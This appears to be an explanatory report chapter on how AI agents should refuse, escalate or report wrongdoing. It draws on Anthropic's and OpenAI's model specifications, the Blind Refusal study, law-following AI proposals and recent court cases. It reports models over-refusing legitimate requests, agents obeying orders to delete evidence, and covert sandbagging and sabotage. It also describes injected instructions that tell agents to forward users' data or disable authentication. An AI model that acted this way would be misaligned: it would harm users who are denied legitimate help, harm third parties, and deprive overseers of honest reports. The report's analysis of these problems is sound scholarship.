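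Most of the respondents came from a single university hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also had a stake in the question, since assigning more responsibility to a company left less for clinicians. Patients, pharmacists and jurors might answer differently. The survey is better evidence of the terms on which clinicians would work with an AI agent than of how a court should divide damages.

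Only 5.3% of respondents thought the AI company should be primarily responsible for setting the confidence level at which an AI agent escalates. Most preferred some kind of regulator or independent body, although no single choice won a majority. Utah's arrangement is a compromise in which the company can propose safety benchmarks but the state must approve them.

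## What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models about refusing

Few of the clinicians in that survey wanted an AI company to decide when an AI agent should stop and ask, but for most agents the model's developer has already decided much of this. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document describing how they want their models to behave, and train the models to follow it. A business that builds a purchasing agent on one of these models starts with what the developer has taught the model about refusing.

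Anthropic sets out principles for its model, Claude, in a document it calls a constitution. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic published the current version in January 2026 and that Claude uses the principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers. OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec, and on 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company made the change because models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

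Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, compared the reorganised text with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Despite the new headings, he found the two similar in practice, with fundamentally the same order of authority and the same red lines. He also thinks OpenAI still relies on rules about how a model should act, while Anthropic puts more weight on character. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, spells out the rules in detail.

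Neither document shows how the models actually behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their makers' published rules, notes that significant gaps remain despite the developers' promises.

### Whose instructions come first

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Its own root rules rank highest, and nobody else can change them. OpenAI's messages to a particular product rank second, followed by instructions from the deployer (which OpenAI calls a "developer") and then the user. Text that the model comes across on a web page or in a file has no authority unless one of these parties grants it some.

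Suppose a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary, but the article ends with an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the odd instruction and ask whether the user meant it. The instruction is much like a forged prescription, because whoever wrote it had no right to give it.

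A ranking like this addresses whether an instruction is authentic, which is only half of what a pharmacist has to check. At the fictional cryptocurrency firm, the right person gave the order to delete the messages, so only a rule that ranked above the firm's own instructions could have prevented the deletion.

Anthropic also distinguishes between itself, deployers and users. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes them as parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. Weighing instructions leaves more to the model's judgement than ranking them does. This is closer to how a pharmacist works. A pharmacist hears from both a doctor and an employer, and can't settle a doubtful prescription by asking who is more senior.

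### Requests that nobody can authorise

Both companies have some fixed rules about what their models must refuse. Anthropic calls its fixed rules "hard constraints", and one of them forbids meaningful help with bioweapons attacks, according to Fortune. OpenAI's root rules forbid sexual content involving minors and detailed instructions for making weapons, among other things. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

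These lists work for requests that are bad whoever makes them. They would have done little against the pill mills, because most opioid prescriptions are legitimate and a corrupt doctor's looks the same as an honest one's. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the pharmacist's duty is a root rule against helping with illicit behaviour. Whether it applies depends on what the user reveals. The model should tell a shopkeeper about common shoplifting methods but refuse someone who asks how to get away with shoplifting. If a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should refuse and offer to help with the insurer.

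OpenAI acknowledges that a thief could pose as a shopkeeper, but treats this as misuse by the user and may take action against the user's account. A pharmacist with good reason to doubt a customer could not treat the problem as the customer's alone, because the corresponding responsibility belongs to the pharmacist. OpenAI's position is reasonable for general information that the thief could find elsewhere. It is much less convincing when an AI agent makes the payment or deletes the file itself, because the agent then completes the harmful act, as a pharmacist does by handing over the pills.

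### Asking before acting

OpenAI wants its models to ask the user before any action that could cause harm if the instruction doesn't fit what the user seems to want, if the user may have made a mistake, or if it is unclear where the instruction came from. In one of its examples, a user tells an AI agent to follow the security procedures on the company's internal website. An attacker has added instructions to the page to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The agent should notice that no ordinary IT department would want this, and check with the user before changing anything.

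The 2026 text has an example closer to the invoice case. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an AI agent that pays bills automatically but asks the user first when the bank details on a bill have changed. The change may indicate fraud, and the user is a good person to ask because the likely culprit is an outsider trying to divert the money.

For longer tasks, OpenAI describes a "scope of autonomy" agreed in advance. An AI agent booking a business trip to London might have a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It should ask before exceeding those limits, even if exceeding them would plainly benefit the user. When the time runs out, it must stop until someone confirms a new scope. OpenAI wants these limits stored in a structured record so that software can enforce and audit them. It also warns against asking too often, because users who have to approve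 trivial steps may get used to approving everything, a problem similar to the one CVS's pharmacists had with alerts.

The 2025 Spec goes directly against pharmacy practice by telling the model to assume good intentions and comply when a user's intent is unclear and nothing else rules out the request. The model should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. For example, if someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius, the model should answer, because the calculation is simple geometry, unless the person has indicated that they want to build the bomb. OpenAI marks the question "do you intend to actually build the bomb?" as a violation.

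There is a decent argument for this rule, although OpenAI doesn't make it there. A person who really means to build the bomb will say no if asked, so the question mostly inconveniences everyone else. Pharmacists face the same difficulty when they ring a corrupt doctor, but they can also ask for a diagnosis or a treatment plan and compare the answer with the patient's history. An AI agent that pays invoices could similarly ask what a payment is for and look for the matching order. So the rule makes sense for a chatbot that has only the user's word to go on, but less sense for an AI agent with access to records.

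The rules on asking can also conflict. An AI agent is allowed to ask the purchasing manager, "Did you mean to pay this supplier?" in case the manager made a mistake, but not to find out whether the manager is stealing. The agent often can't tell from a strange invoice whether the cause is a mistake or theft.

A deployer can deal with much of this. Its instructions outrank the user's, so it can require the AI agent to refer certain payments to the finance director, and the purchasing manager can't cancel that requirement. But in most of OpenAI's examples of asking, the model asks the user. That makes sense for a product that one person uses alone, but works poorly in a business where the user may be the suspect.

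In 2025 OpenAI treated the duty to limit side effects, such as deleting files or spending money, as a root rule. In 2026 the company made it a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. The change seems harmless when the side effects affect only the user, as when someone wants old emails deleted without a backup. It is harder to defend when they affect an outsider who has not agreed to relax the safeguard. Other root rules still apply in that case, but they are aimed at more serious or obvious wrongs.

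### Refusing without sabotage

Anthropic wants Claude to refuse openly. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes passages saying that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It must not "sandbag", meaning deliberately do worse work while implying that this is its best. It may withhold its reasons if that seems prudent, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector within the conversation".

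The pharmacist in Sanford who falsely told customers that oxycodone was out of stock broke this rule. Such excuses spare the pharmacist an argument, but patients in pain may wait for a delivery that will not help them, and the refusal goes unreviewed because nobody else knows about it.

Sabotage by an AI agent could do more damage than an open refusal. An agent might suspect that a report will mislead investors and quietly put wrong figures in it. If the suspicion is mistaken, an honest company publishes false accounts. Even if it is right, the company's auditors may waste weeks on the errors the agent added. An open refusal lets somebody else do the work or investigate the suspicion.

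OpenAI's approach is similar. A model that can't fulfil an instruction should say so, within some limits on revealing confidential information, and do the rest of the task if possible. It should not mislead people by leaving out something that would materially change their understanding. The 2025 text made this a default, while the ban on pursuing other goals was a root rule.

The permission to withhold reasons makes sense with a suspected fraudster, who could use an explanation to write a better request. But the deployer needs the reasons to tell a sound refusal from a mistaken one. It could have the AI agent give the user a short refusal and write the full reason in a log that only reviewers can see.

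OpenAI already suggests documenting irreversible actions and how to undo them, but that records what the agent did, not why. Some of its models reason in hidden text before they answer, and deployers see at most a summary of it. Deployers should therefore require the agent to state its reasons explicitly and not count on recovering them afterwards.

### Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders

A pharmacist who suspects a pill mill can call the DEA. In 2025 OpenAI forbade its models to do the equivalent. Under a root rule, they must not pursue goals beyond their instructions, which includes acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality", for example by whistleblowing. The company itself still monitors use of its products automatically, and after a person has reviewed a case, it may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. Ordinary fraud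 would presumably not meet that standard.

Anthropic's phrase about objecting "within the conversation" suggests that Claude, too, should take its objection to the person who made the request.

The strongest reason for this restraint is how many innocent people an AI agent could accuse. Suppose copies of one model carry out 10 million tasks a day, and 100 of these involve serious crime. The model correctly flags 90 of the 100, but also flags one in every 1,000 innocent tasks. It would then send the police 90 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones each day. A pharmacist with the same error rate would make a false accusation only once every few weeks or months, and could talk to colleagues first. The figures are invented, but for any rare crime, false reports will outnumber correct ones unless false alarms are even rarer than the crime.

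An AI agent often knows too little to accuse anyone. OpenAI says that a model may not be able to tell whether there is a user separate from the deployer, and that in very long conversations it may no longer see the earlier messages. A contract the agent has never seen may explain a strange payment. Someone could also plant false messages to make an agent report a rival, as the attacker in OpenAI's example planted instructions on the company's website.

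OpenAI gave a broader reason in March 2026. It said that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The 2026 Spec adds that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency. The model may suggest that a user will regret sending an angry email, but the decision is the user's. The Decoder reports that Anthropic argues people need to stay involved so they can monitor and correct models. A model with slightly wrong values could be confident it was doing right, and it would be much harder to correct if it acted on that confidence.

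### The obedient accomplice

The objection to all this is that a deferential AI agent can help its user do wrong. A dishonest chief executive who relies on staff to delete evidence must find people willing to do it, and any of them might report it. An AI agent that does as it is told and never reports anything would let the chief executive delete the evidence without involving anyone else.

The companies' reasons for caution address only part of this, because they apply much more strongly to reporting than to refusing. If an AI agent that knows little about the situation refuses to delete the messages, someone better informed can still delete them later, whereas nobody can undo a deletion. The argument about many copies is also a reason for caution about obeying, since a model that wrongly obeys one dishonest chief executive will probably obey the others. OpenAI's ban on illicit help should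 in any case lead its models to refuse to destroy evidence. So the published rules don't require the kind of obedience that most of Rivasseau's models showed.

Anthropic and OpenAI give less helpful guidance about what a model should do after it refuses. The injured employee in that experiment was asking for help, and the chief executive was very unlikely to provide it. OpenAI has a root rule that models should try to prevent imminent harm, but its examples involve warning the user. If a user reports a stranger lingering outside the house at night, the model should advise calling the emergency services, and OpenAI considers it overstepping for the model to contact the police itself. That is reasonable when the user can call for help, but at the cryptocurrency firm the user was apparently the source of the danger.

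GPT-5.2 nevertheless tried to get help. Whether OpenAI's rules permitted this is debatable. The duty to prevent harm supports it, but the ban on acting as an enforcer may not. If the two do conflict, the model is supposed to do nothing, which would be terrible here. An exception seems justified when a person is in immediate physical danger and can't call for help. Calling an ambulance accuses nobody of a crime, and a needless call does limited harm.

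For fraud and other wrongdoing that isn't an emergency, the deployer could name someone in the company, such as the head of compliance or a board member, to whom the AI agent can always escalate. This person would filter out most false alarms before they reached the police. Having such a contact would not help if the whole company were corrupt, or if escalating achieved as little as it did at CVS. The company's records may then be the only way for an outsider to discover what happened, which is another reason to keep them where the chief executive can't have them deleted.

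### Requests to get round unjust rules

Tests of over-refusal have mostly used requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested harder cases, in which users wanted to break a rule that didn't deserve obedience. In one case, a journalist under an authoritarian government wanted to get round censorship. Two chatbots received the same message, and one gave useful advice while the other refused.

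The researchers used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule. About a sixth were controls, in which the rule was fair and the model should refuse. In the rest, the rule came from someone with no right to impose it, was unjust or absurd, was unfairly applied, or was sound but the user had a compelling reason to break it. The rule-makers ranged from national governments to employers, landlords, schools and families. Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person might have defended the rule, and two human reviewers later passed 98% of a sample of 200.

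The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained advice the user could act on. The models helped with 4.2% of requests to get round a good rule and 24.6% of requests to get round a bad one. They refused or deflected the other 75.4% of requests about bad rules (14,650 of 19,430).

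Some of those refusals had a separate justification, because a helpful answer would have needed knowledge that was dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. The checks had flagged 57.4% of the bad-rule cases for this reason, but models also refused 59.6% of the cases without that flag.

The models differed widely in how often they helped with requests to get round bad rules. Five configurations of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of them, and letting the model reason first made almost no difference. Grok 4 helped with 58.0%, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to get round good rules. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok 4 was more permissive overall and no better at telling good rules from bad ones.

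That is a little harsh. Grok 4's two rates differed by 24.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average of about 20. Whether it did better than the average model depends on how bad each error is. In 100 requests of each kind, it wrongly refused about 33 fewer people than the average model and wrongly helped about 29 more. If the two kinds of request are equally common, Grok 4 did better only if helping someone break a good rule is no more than about 1.1 times as bad as refusing someone who faces a bad one. For most rules about safety or fraud, helping someone break them is surely much worse than that.

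An earlier study of 32 models, cited by Pattison and colleagues, found the same trade-off. Models that scored higher on safety also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.89.

The 75.4% figure probably overstates how often the models were wrong. It includes deflections, in which a model offered sympathy or explained how to appeal, and an appeal would have been the better course for some users. Some caution is also reasonable because a user could invent the unjust landlord. The researchers made sure that each story, if true, showed the rule to be indefensible, but a model in use cannot confirm the story. The models had to answer at once, without records or anyone to consult, whereas the Utah agent could escalate a doubtful renewal to a doctor.

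The word "blind" is also questionable. In more than half of their refusals, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. Pattison and colleagues take this to mean that the models could reason about the rule but did not act on their reasoning. However, human reviewers found that the AI judge credited models with such reasoning too readily. The judge also found that about 70% of the unhelpful answers mentioned some other harm, a figure the researchers think is too high. If even half of those mentions were genuine, many of the models were refusing for a reason.

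OpenAI's models look rather strict by the company's own rules. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model should never refuse unless the chain of command requires it. Breaking a national law may well count as illicit behaviour, but only about a fifth of the bad-rule cases involved governments. It is not obvious why a model should refuse to help someone get round a housing association's absurd rule.

### Opposite errors in different tests

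These results look very different from those of the earlier experiments, in which models were far too willing to carry out bad orders.

| Test | Models | Acted on a bad request | Refused a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | GPT-4 | 93% | Under 4% |
| Declaring income in a tax game | GPT-4 | 61% | Under 4% |
| Deleting evidence | 16 models | 66% | Not tested |
| Getting round rules | 18 configurations | 4.2% | 75.4% |

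The tests used different models and differ in almost every other way, so their percentages are not directly comparable. They do show that a single score for a model's overall caution would be misleading. A deployer that saw only the last row might expect its AI agent to refuse too much, and later find that it had deleted evidence.

One possible explanation is that developers have trained models mainly to recognise dangerous requests for advice. A message asking how to break a rule resembles those requests, while an order to delete files or enter a number looks like ordinary office work. Another possible explanation is that models tend to side with whoever is in charge. Most models obeyed the order from the person in charge at the cryptocurrency firm, and in Blind Refusal most refused to help a user defy the person in charge. This second explanation fits the die-roll game less well, because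 its participants had no special authority.

An experiment could test whether an AI agent judges requests by how they look or sides with authority. A manager might ask it to delete safety complaints, and an employee might ask it to restore complaints that the manager had improperly deleted. If the agent judges requests by how they look, it should treat these two similarly, since both involve changing files. If it sides with authority, it should obey the manager and refuse the employee.

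## The proposal to give AI agents legal duties

When a manager tells a human employee to delete safety complaints, the employee can rely on the law as well as company policy. American law limits how far anyone has to obey an employer or a client. These limits come from the law of agency, which applies when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control, as employees, estate agents and lawyers do. Courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of this law that the American Law Institute published in 2006.

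Under these rules, a human agent must be loyal to the principal and carry out the principal's lawful instructions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a promise to do something unlawful is unenforceable, so a principal can't win damages from a human agent who backs out. A human agent who goes ahead is personally liable for the wrong, even if the principal ordered it. The principal may be liable too, so the injured person can often sue both.

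*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, shows how legal duties affect an estate agent. The owner of a house with a crack in it tells the estate agent to describe it as well maintained. The estate agent refuses, because lying could lead to a lost licence and a lawsuit from the buyers, and insurance might not cover intentional fraud. If the lie added $20,000 to the price and the estate agent earned a 3% commission, the estate agent would gain only $600 for risking a career.

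An AI agent selling the same house has no licence, savings or commission to lose. In the paper's hypothetical example, it writes the false description unless somebody has built in a rule against helping with fraud. The example shows why the law of agency can't simply carry over to AI agents. The rule that nobody has to obey an unlawful order works largely because human agents have something to lose by obeying one.

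### Loyal, but only within the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build "law-following AIs", which serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law, even when ordered to. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which consider the law only because breaking it could get their principals into trouble. A henchman still obeys many laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it breaks one whenever that seems worth the risk. The researchers expect henchmen to sell well if nobody prevents it, because many ordinary people wouldn't mind an assistant that breaks a few rules for them.

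The proposal covers only some laws, and O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). They are most confident about AI agents that do government work and unsure how far the proposal should go in private business. Their main concern in 2025 was future AI agents that could do anything on a computer as well as a human expert.

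In one of their examples, a prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his sight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a note from the prison doctor telling the prison pharmacist to withhold the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden for this, and the state would probably pay the damages. But if an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note, he may have nobody to sue, because the AI agent isn't a person under the relevant law, the state is immune, and the pharmacist was deceived.

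That result depends on the state having very strong immunity, and a legislature could change it by letting prisoners sue the state. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a similar change for the federal government. But compensation wouldn't restore the prisoner's sight, which is a good reason to want an AI agent that would never forge the note.

They would therefore require an AI agent to pass a test of how well it follows the law before taking a sensitive government job. For private companies, they consider milder rules, such as making developers disclose which laws their AI agents follow and how reliably. If a henchman caused harm, a court could treat the decision to develop or use it as negligent in itself. A court could also let people cancel contracts that a henchman talked them into.

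They also fear that henchmen would make it easier to seize power. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse to take part. A government staffed by AI agents that obey every order would lack that protection. The chief executive who no longer needs a willing employee to delete the evidence presents the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Duties without rights

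American law imposes duties on people and organisations, and an AI agent is neither. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, admits that telling AI agents to follow the law is currently a bit like telling cows to follow it. There are two ways to address this. A court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, which O'Keefe calls the "Fictive Approach". Or the law could give AI agents duties of their own, which he calls the "Actual Approach".

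The Fictive Approach is easier to adopt because it needs no new legal category. It also matches how people talk, since someone who says a chatbot infringed copyright probably means that a person who did the same would have infringed it. Lawyers already reason this way about immunity when they discuss whether a king acted unlawfully even if nobody can prosecute him.

O'Keefe prefers the Actual Approach, mainly because AI agents may soon do things that no human could. For example, if two rival shops used copies of the same AI agent to set prices, and each copy could predict almost perfectly what the other would charge, prices could rise without the copies exchanging any messages. Asking whether two human managers would have broken competition law doesn't help much, because human managers couldn't have predicted each other's prices that accurately.

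The Fictive Approach also can't be applied to a law written only for AI agents, since no human could break it. This is less of a problem because a legislature that wants such a rule can address it to the companies that deploy the agents, as it does with rules about cars or medicines.

However, giving the AI agent its own legal duty would help with vicarious liability. In the earlier example of the $1,000 overdose, a court could find that the agent had broken a legal duty to check the dose, and then order the pharmacy chain to pay the agent's $300 share. O'Keefe concedes that courts could get the same result by extending the fiction, but thinks real duties would be simpler.

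O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors" that have duties but no rights, rather than legal persons, who have both. Rights and duties don't always go together, since young children have rights but fewer duties than adults. They compare such an agent to a knife that could detect that it was about to be used in a murder and retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require such a knife to do so. They acknowledge that the historical example of duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model, and they leave open whether AI agents should eventually have rights.

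Many laws also depend on what someone knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to apply such laws to AI agents. A court might presume that an AI agent knew whatever was in the material it had received for the task. It might also use the agent's written reasoning as evidence, though they warn that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. For some purposes, the law could ignore mental states. An AI agent that never makes false statements when asking people for money complies with the law against knowingly making them, whatever it knows.

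### Why O'Keefe would not rely on making the principal pay

A simpler plan would be to leave AI agents without duties and make their principals pay for any harm. O'Keefe had argued against relying on this three years earlier in *Law-Following AI 4*, posted under the first name Cullen (2022). The post begins by comparing human and AI agents. When a human agent harms someone for a principal's benefit, the law can deter both of them. An AI agent can't be sued, so the law has to influence it through its principal. An AI agent that aims to protect its principal from lawsuits would have some reason to avoid causing harm.

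But the AI agent could protect the principal equally well by hiding what it did. Suppose the lie about the cracked house is worth $20,000 to the seller, who would owe $100,000 if the buyers found out. With a 30% chance of discovery, the expected cost is $30,000, so the agent tells the truth. If deleting its records cuts that chance to 10%, the expected cost falls to $10,000 and lying becomes profitable.

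The post adds that legal scholars disagree about which harms caused by an AI agent its principal would have to pay for. Even if they agreed, an AI agent would be under less legal pressure than a human doing the same job, because the human would usually be liable alongside the employer.

O'Keefe considered the last step decisive. To hold the principal liable, courts need some account of when an AI agent's conduct counts as a legal wrong. For that liability to influence the agent, the agent must be able to apply the account to its own plans. An agent that can do that may as well refuse to commit the wrong, without first estimating what the principal would have to pay. This also removes the advantage of hiding, because the lie is still illegal even if deleting the records makes the seller less likely to pay.

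The argument is convincing for the AI agent's own decisions. But liability can also give the developer and deployer a reason to train and test the AI agent properly, long before it makes those decisions. The 2022 post accepts that such incentives matter, and the 2025 article presents law-following as an addition to liability rules. The argument also depends on developers being able to reliably train an AI agent to follow the law, and O'Keefe and colleagues say that existing methods give no strong guarantee of this. If an AI agent obeys the law in 99% of cases, someone still has to compensate the people it harms in the other 1%.

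### Whether agency law fits AI agents

O'Keefe and colleagues borrow ideas from the law of agency without claiming that all of it should apply to AI agents. Other writers disagree about how much of it is useful.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) finds agency law a good guide to what can go wrong with AI agents. For example, a user might give an AI agent $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which products it may sell or how it may advertise them. Human agents also receive incomplete instructions, and the Restatement of Agency requires them to interpret reasonably what the principal wants and sometimes to ask. They must also tell the principal about important facts and put the principal's interests first.

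Kolt is less hopeful about rewards, monitoring and punishment, the usual ways of making human agents do these things. These methods may fail with AI agents that work at enormous speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt therefore calls for new liability rules and new technical systems that make AI agents' activities visible.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, go further in that direction. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and leave software engineers to find the means. Much of their answer relies on application programming interfaces, the fixed channels through which one program sends requests to another. A bank could, for instance, set up its interface to reject any transfer over $10,000, whatever the AI agent decided. This would limit the agent more firmly than any threat of punishment could limit a human employee.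 But an interface that checks only amounts would let through a $9,800 payment to a supplier who lives at the purchasing manager's address. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train AI agents to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, goals they think computer scientists have neglected.

*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that the comparison is misleading. Its example is LitAI, a hypothetical literary agency whose AI agents pitch books to publishers. The author of a book wants the best offer, LitAI may prefer publishers it has deals with, and the developer of the underlying model has its own rules. An AI agent that answers to all of them can't give the author the undivided loyalty that agency law expects. It also can't count as a subagent, someone an agent appoints to do part of the job, because a subagent must be personally liable and must put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's.

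The paper argues that vicarious liability fits just as badly, because courts ask whether an employee was doing the job or pursuing personal business, and an AI agent rarely has any personal business. The paper concludes that LitAI should answer for everything its AI agents do.

The objection about divided loyalty would rule out many human professionals too. The Restatement allows a human agent to serve several principals if they all consent, and a pharmacist serves both a patient and an employer. The duty to obey the law is the same whoever gives the order, so an AI agent can refuse to commit fraud without settling whose agent it is. Loyalty remains a problem when every option is legal, as when LitAI's AI agent chooses which publisher to approach first.

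The objection that an AI agent can't be deterred is much stronger, but none of these writers rely on deterring the agent. They all want somebody to change how AI agents are built. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds a useful warning that liability may lead companies to throw away their logs instead of improving their AI agents.

### An order that is legal only if its purpose is proper

A law-following AI can most easily judge acts that are illegal whoever orders them, such as lying to buyers about a crack. The purchasing manager's $9,800 payment is harder to judge because paying a supplier is normally legal. The payment may be theft, or it may go to a genuine family business that the finance director has approved.

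O'Keefe and colleagues discuss how an AI agent should decide whether an act is illegal. Its own reading of the law could lead it to eccentric conclusions, so they find it more appealing to have the agent predict what a court would decide. The agent could not count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence, and in hard cases it could consult a lawyer. These methods help when the meaning of the law is in doubt. In the invoice case, the law of theft is clear enough, but the agent lacks the facts. A court would hear witnesses before ruling, whereas the agent has to act on the payment now, and the finance director can help it more than a lawyer can.

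Prescriptions are harder still, because the law requires a judgement about their purpose. Federal appeals courts have disagreed since the Neumann ruling about how much a pharmacist must know. An AI agent that predicted these courts' decisions might lawfully fill a doubtful prescription in Louisiana but have to refuse the same one in Ohio.

A rule based on knowledge also gives a law-following AI little reason to investigate. It could stay within the law without ever comparing different customers' prescriptions, as long as this did not amount to wilful blindness.

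O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a better test for such cases, which is to ask whether a reasonable person with the AI agent's information and mental abilities would have expected the harm. This test becomes stricter as AI agents improve. An AI agent that could compare thousands of prescriptions at once would have little excuse for missing a pattern like the one in Sanford.

The proposal also allows a law-following AI to sometimes do something that could turn out to be illegal, but it doesn't specify how likely illegality has to be before the AI should refuse. If that threshold were very low, the AI agent would over-refuse as badly as a pharmacy that fears large fines, so a duty to follow the law needs to come with a duty to escalate.

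O'Keefe and colleagues would rather align AI agents with the law than with values chosen by a developer's staff, because elected legislatures make laws and courts settle disputes about them. That is a good argument in a working democracy, but some laws have improper purposes. The argument is poor in the case of the journalist in *Blind Refusal* who wanted to get round an authoritarian government's censorship. O'Keefe and colleagues do say that the law need not be the only constraint on an AI agent.

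Even in a democracy, the person who gives an order may also have the power to declare it legal. An American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the rest of the executive branch. If a president orders a government AI agent to do something that looks illegal and also declares it lawful, checking with the president would help little, just as a pharmacist would gain little by phoning a corrupt doctor about a suspicious prescription. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the AI agent to refuse. They suggest that disputes about the law governing such agents go to panels of federal judges drawn at random from around the country, so that no single judge could change how all the agents behave. The AI agent would need to hold the order until the panel ruled, which would take time.

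## Courts and statutes on who pays for an AI agent's acts

American law gives an AI agent no duties of its own, so anyone it harms has to sue a company or a person. Few courts have ruled on such claims, and most of the rulings concern chatbots or screening software, not AI agents that pay bills. Still, courts have begun to settle which companies can be held liable.

### A chatbot's promise and a screening program

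After a death in the family in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's real policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for that information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website less than another. The decision does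 not bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply just as well to an AI agent that makes promises for its deployer.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued a supplier of screening software for discrimination, rather than the employers that used it. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. She distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria by rote from software that takes part in the decision. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

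The "agent" in that case is Workday the company, so the ruling doesn't make software a legal agent. The ruling also relies on discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents, so a supplier whose AI agent paid a swindler would not be liable on the same basis.

### A companion app as a product

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also kept Google, which had allegedly supplied technology for the app, in the case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was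 defective.

If software counts as a product, strict liability may apply, which could help Sam Nelson's parents in their suit against OpenAI. It is less useful for purely financial losses, which American product liability law generally doesn't cover, unlike injuries and property damage. A firm whose AI agent paid a false invoice would probably have to sue for negligence or breach of contract.

### Amazon's case against a shopping agent

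A major 2026 ruling concerns the Assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The Assistant can enter a user's Amazon account and buy things for them. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

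Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a trial judge barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's store. The judge thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, regardless of what the account holder had allowed (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

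The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August, reasoning that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court found Amazon unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity because, on the evidence so far, it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. It also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. On 10 September it rejected Amazon's further attempt to block the Assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

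If courts extended this reasoning, a company that runs an AI agent could answer most complaints by pointing to the user, much as Albertsons pointed to the doctors. But the Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims.

In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, discusses what the ruling means for users. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so Amazon may have claims against users. That would be odd, because Amazon warned Perplexity, and many users may never have heard of the warning. Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at what a supplier does to help its users. A supplier that helps enough could become the legally responsible party, but nobody yet knows how much help that would take.

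### Statutes in California and Europe

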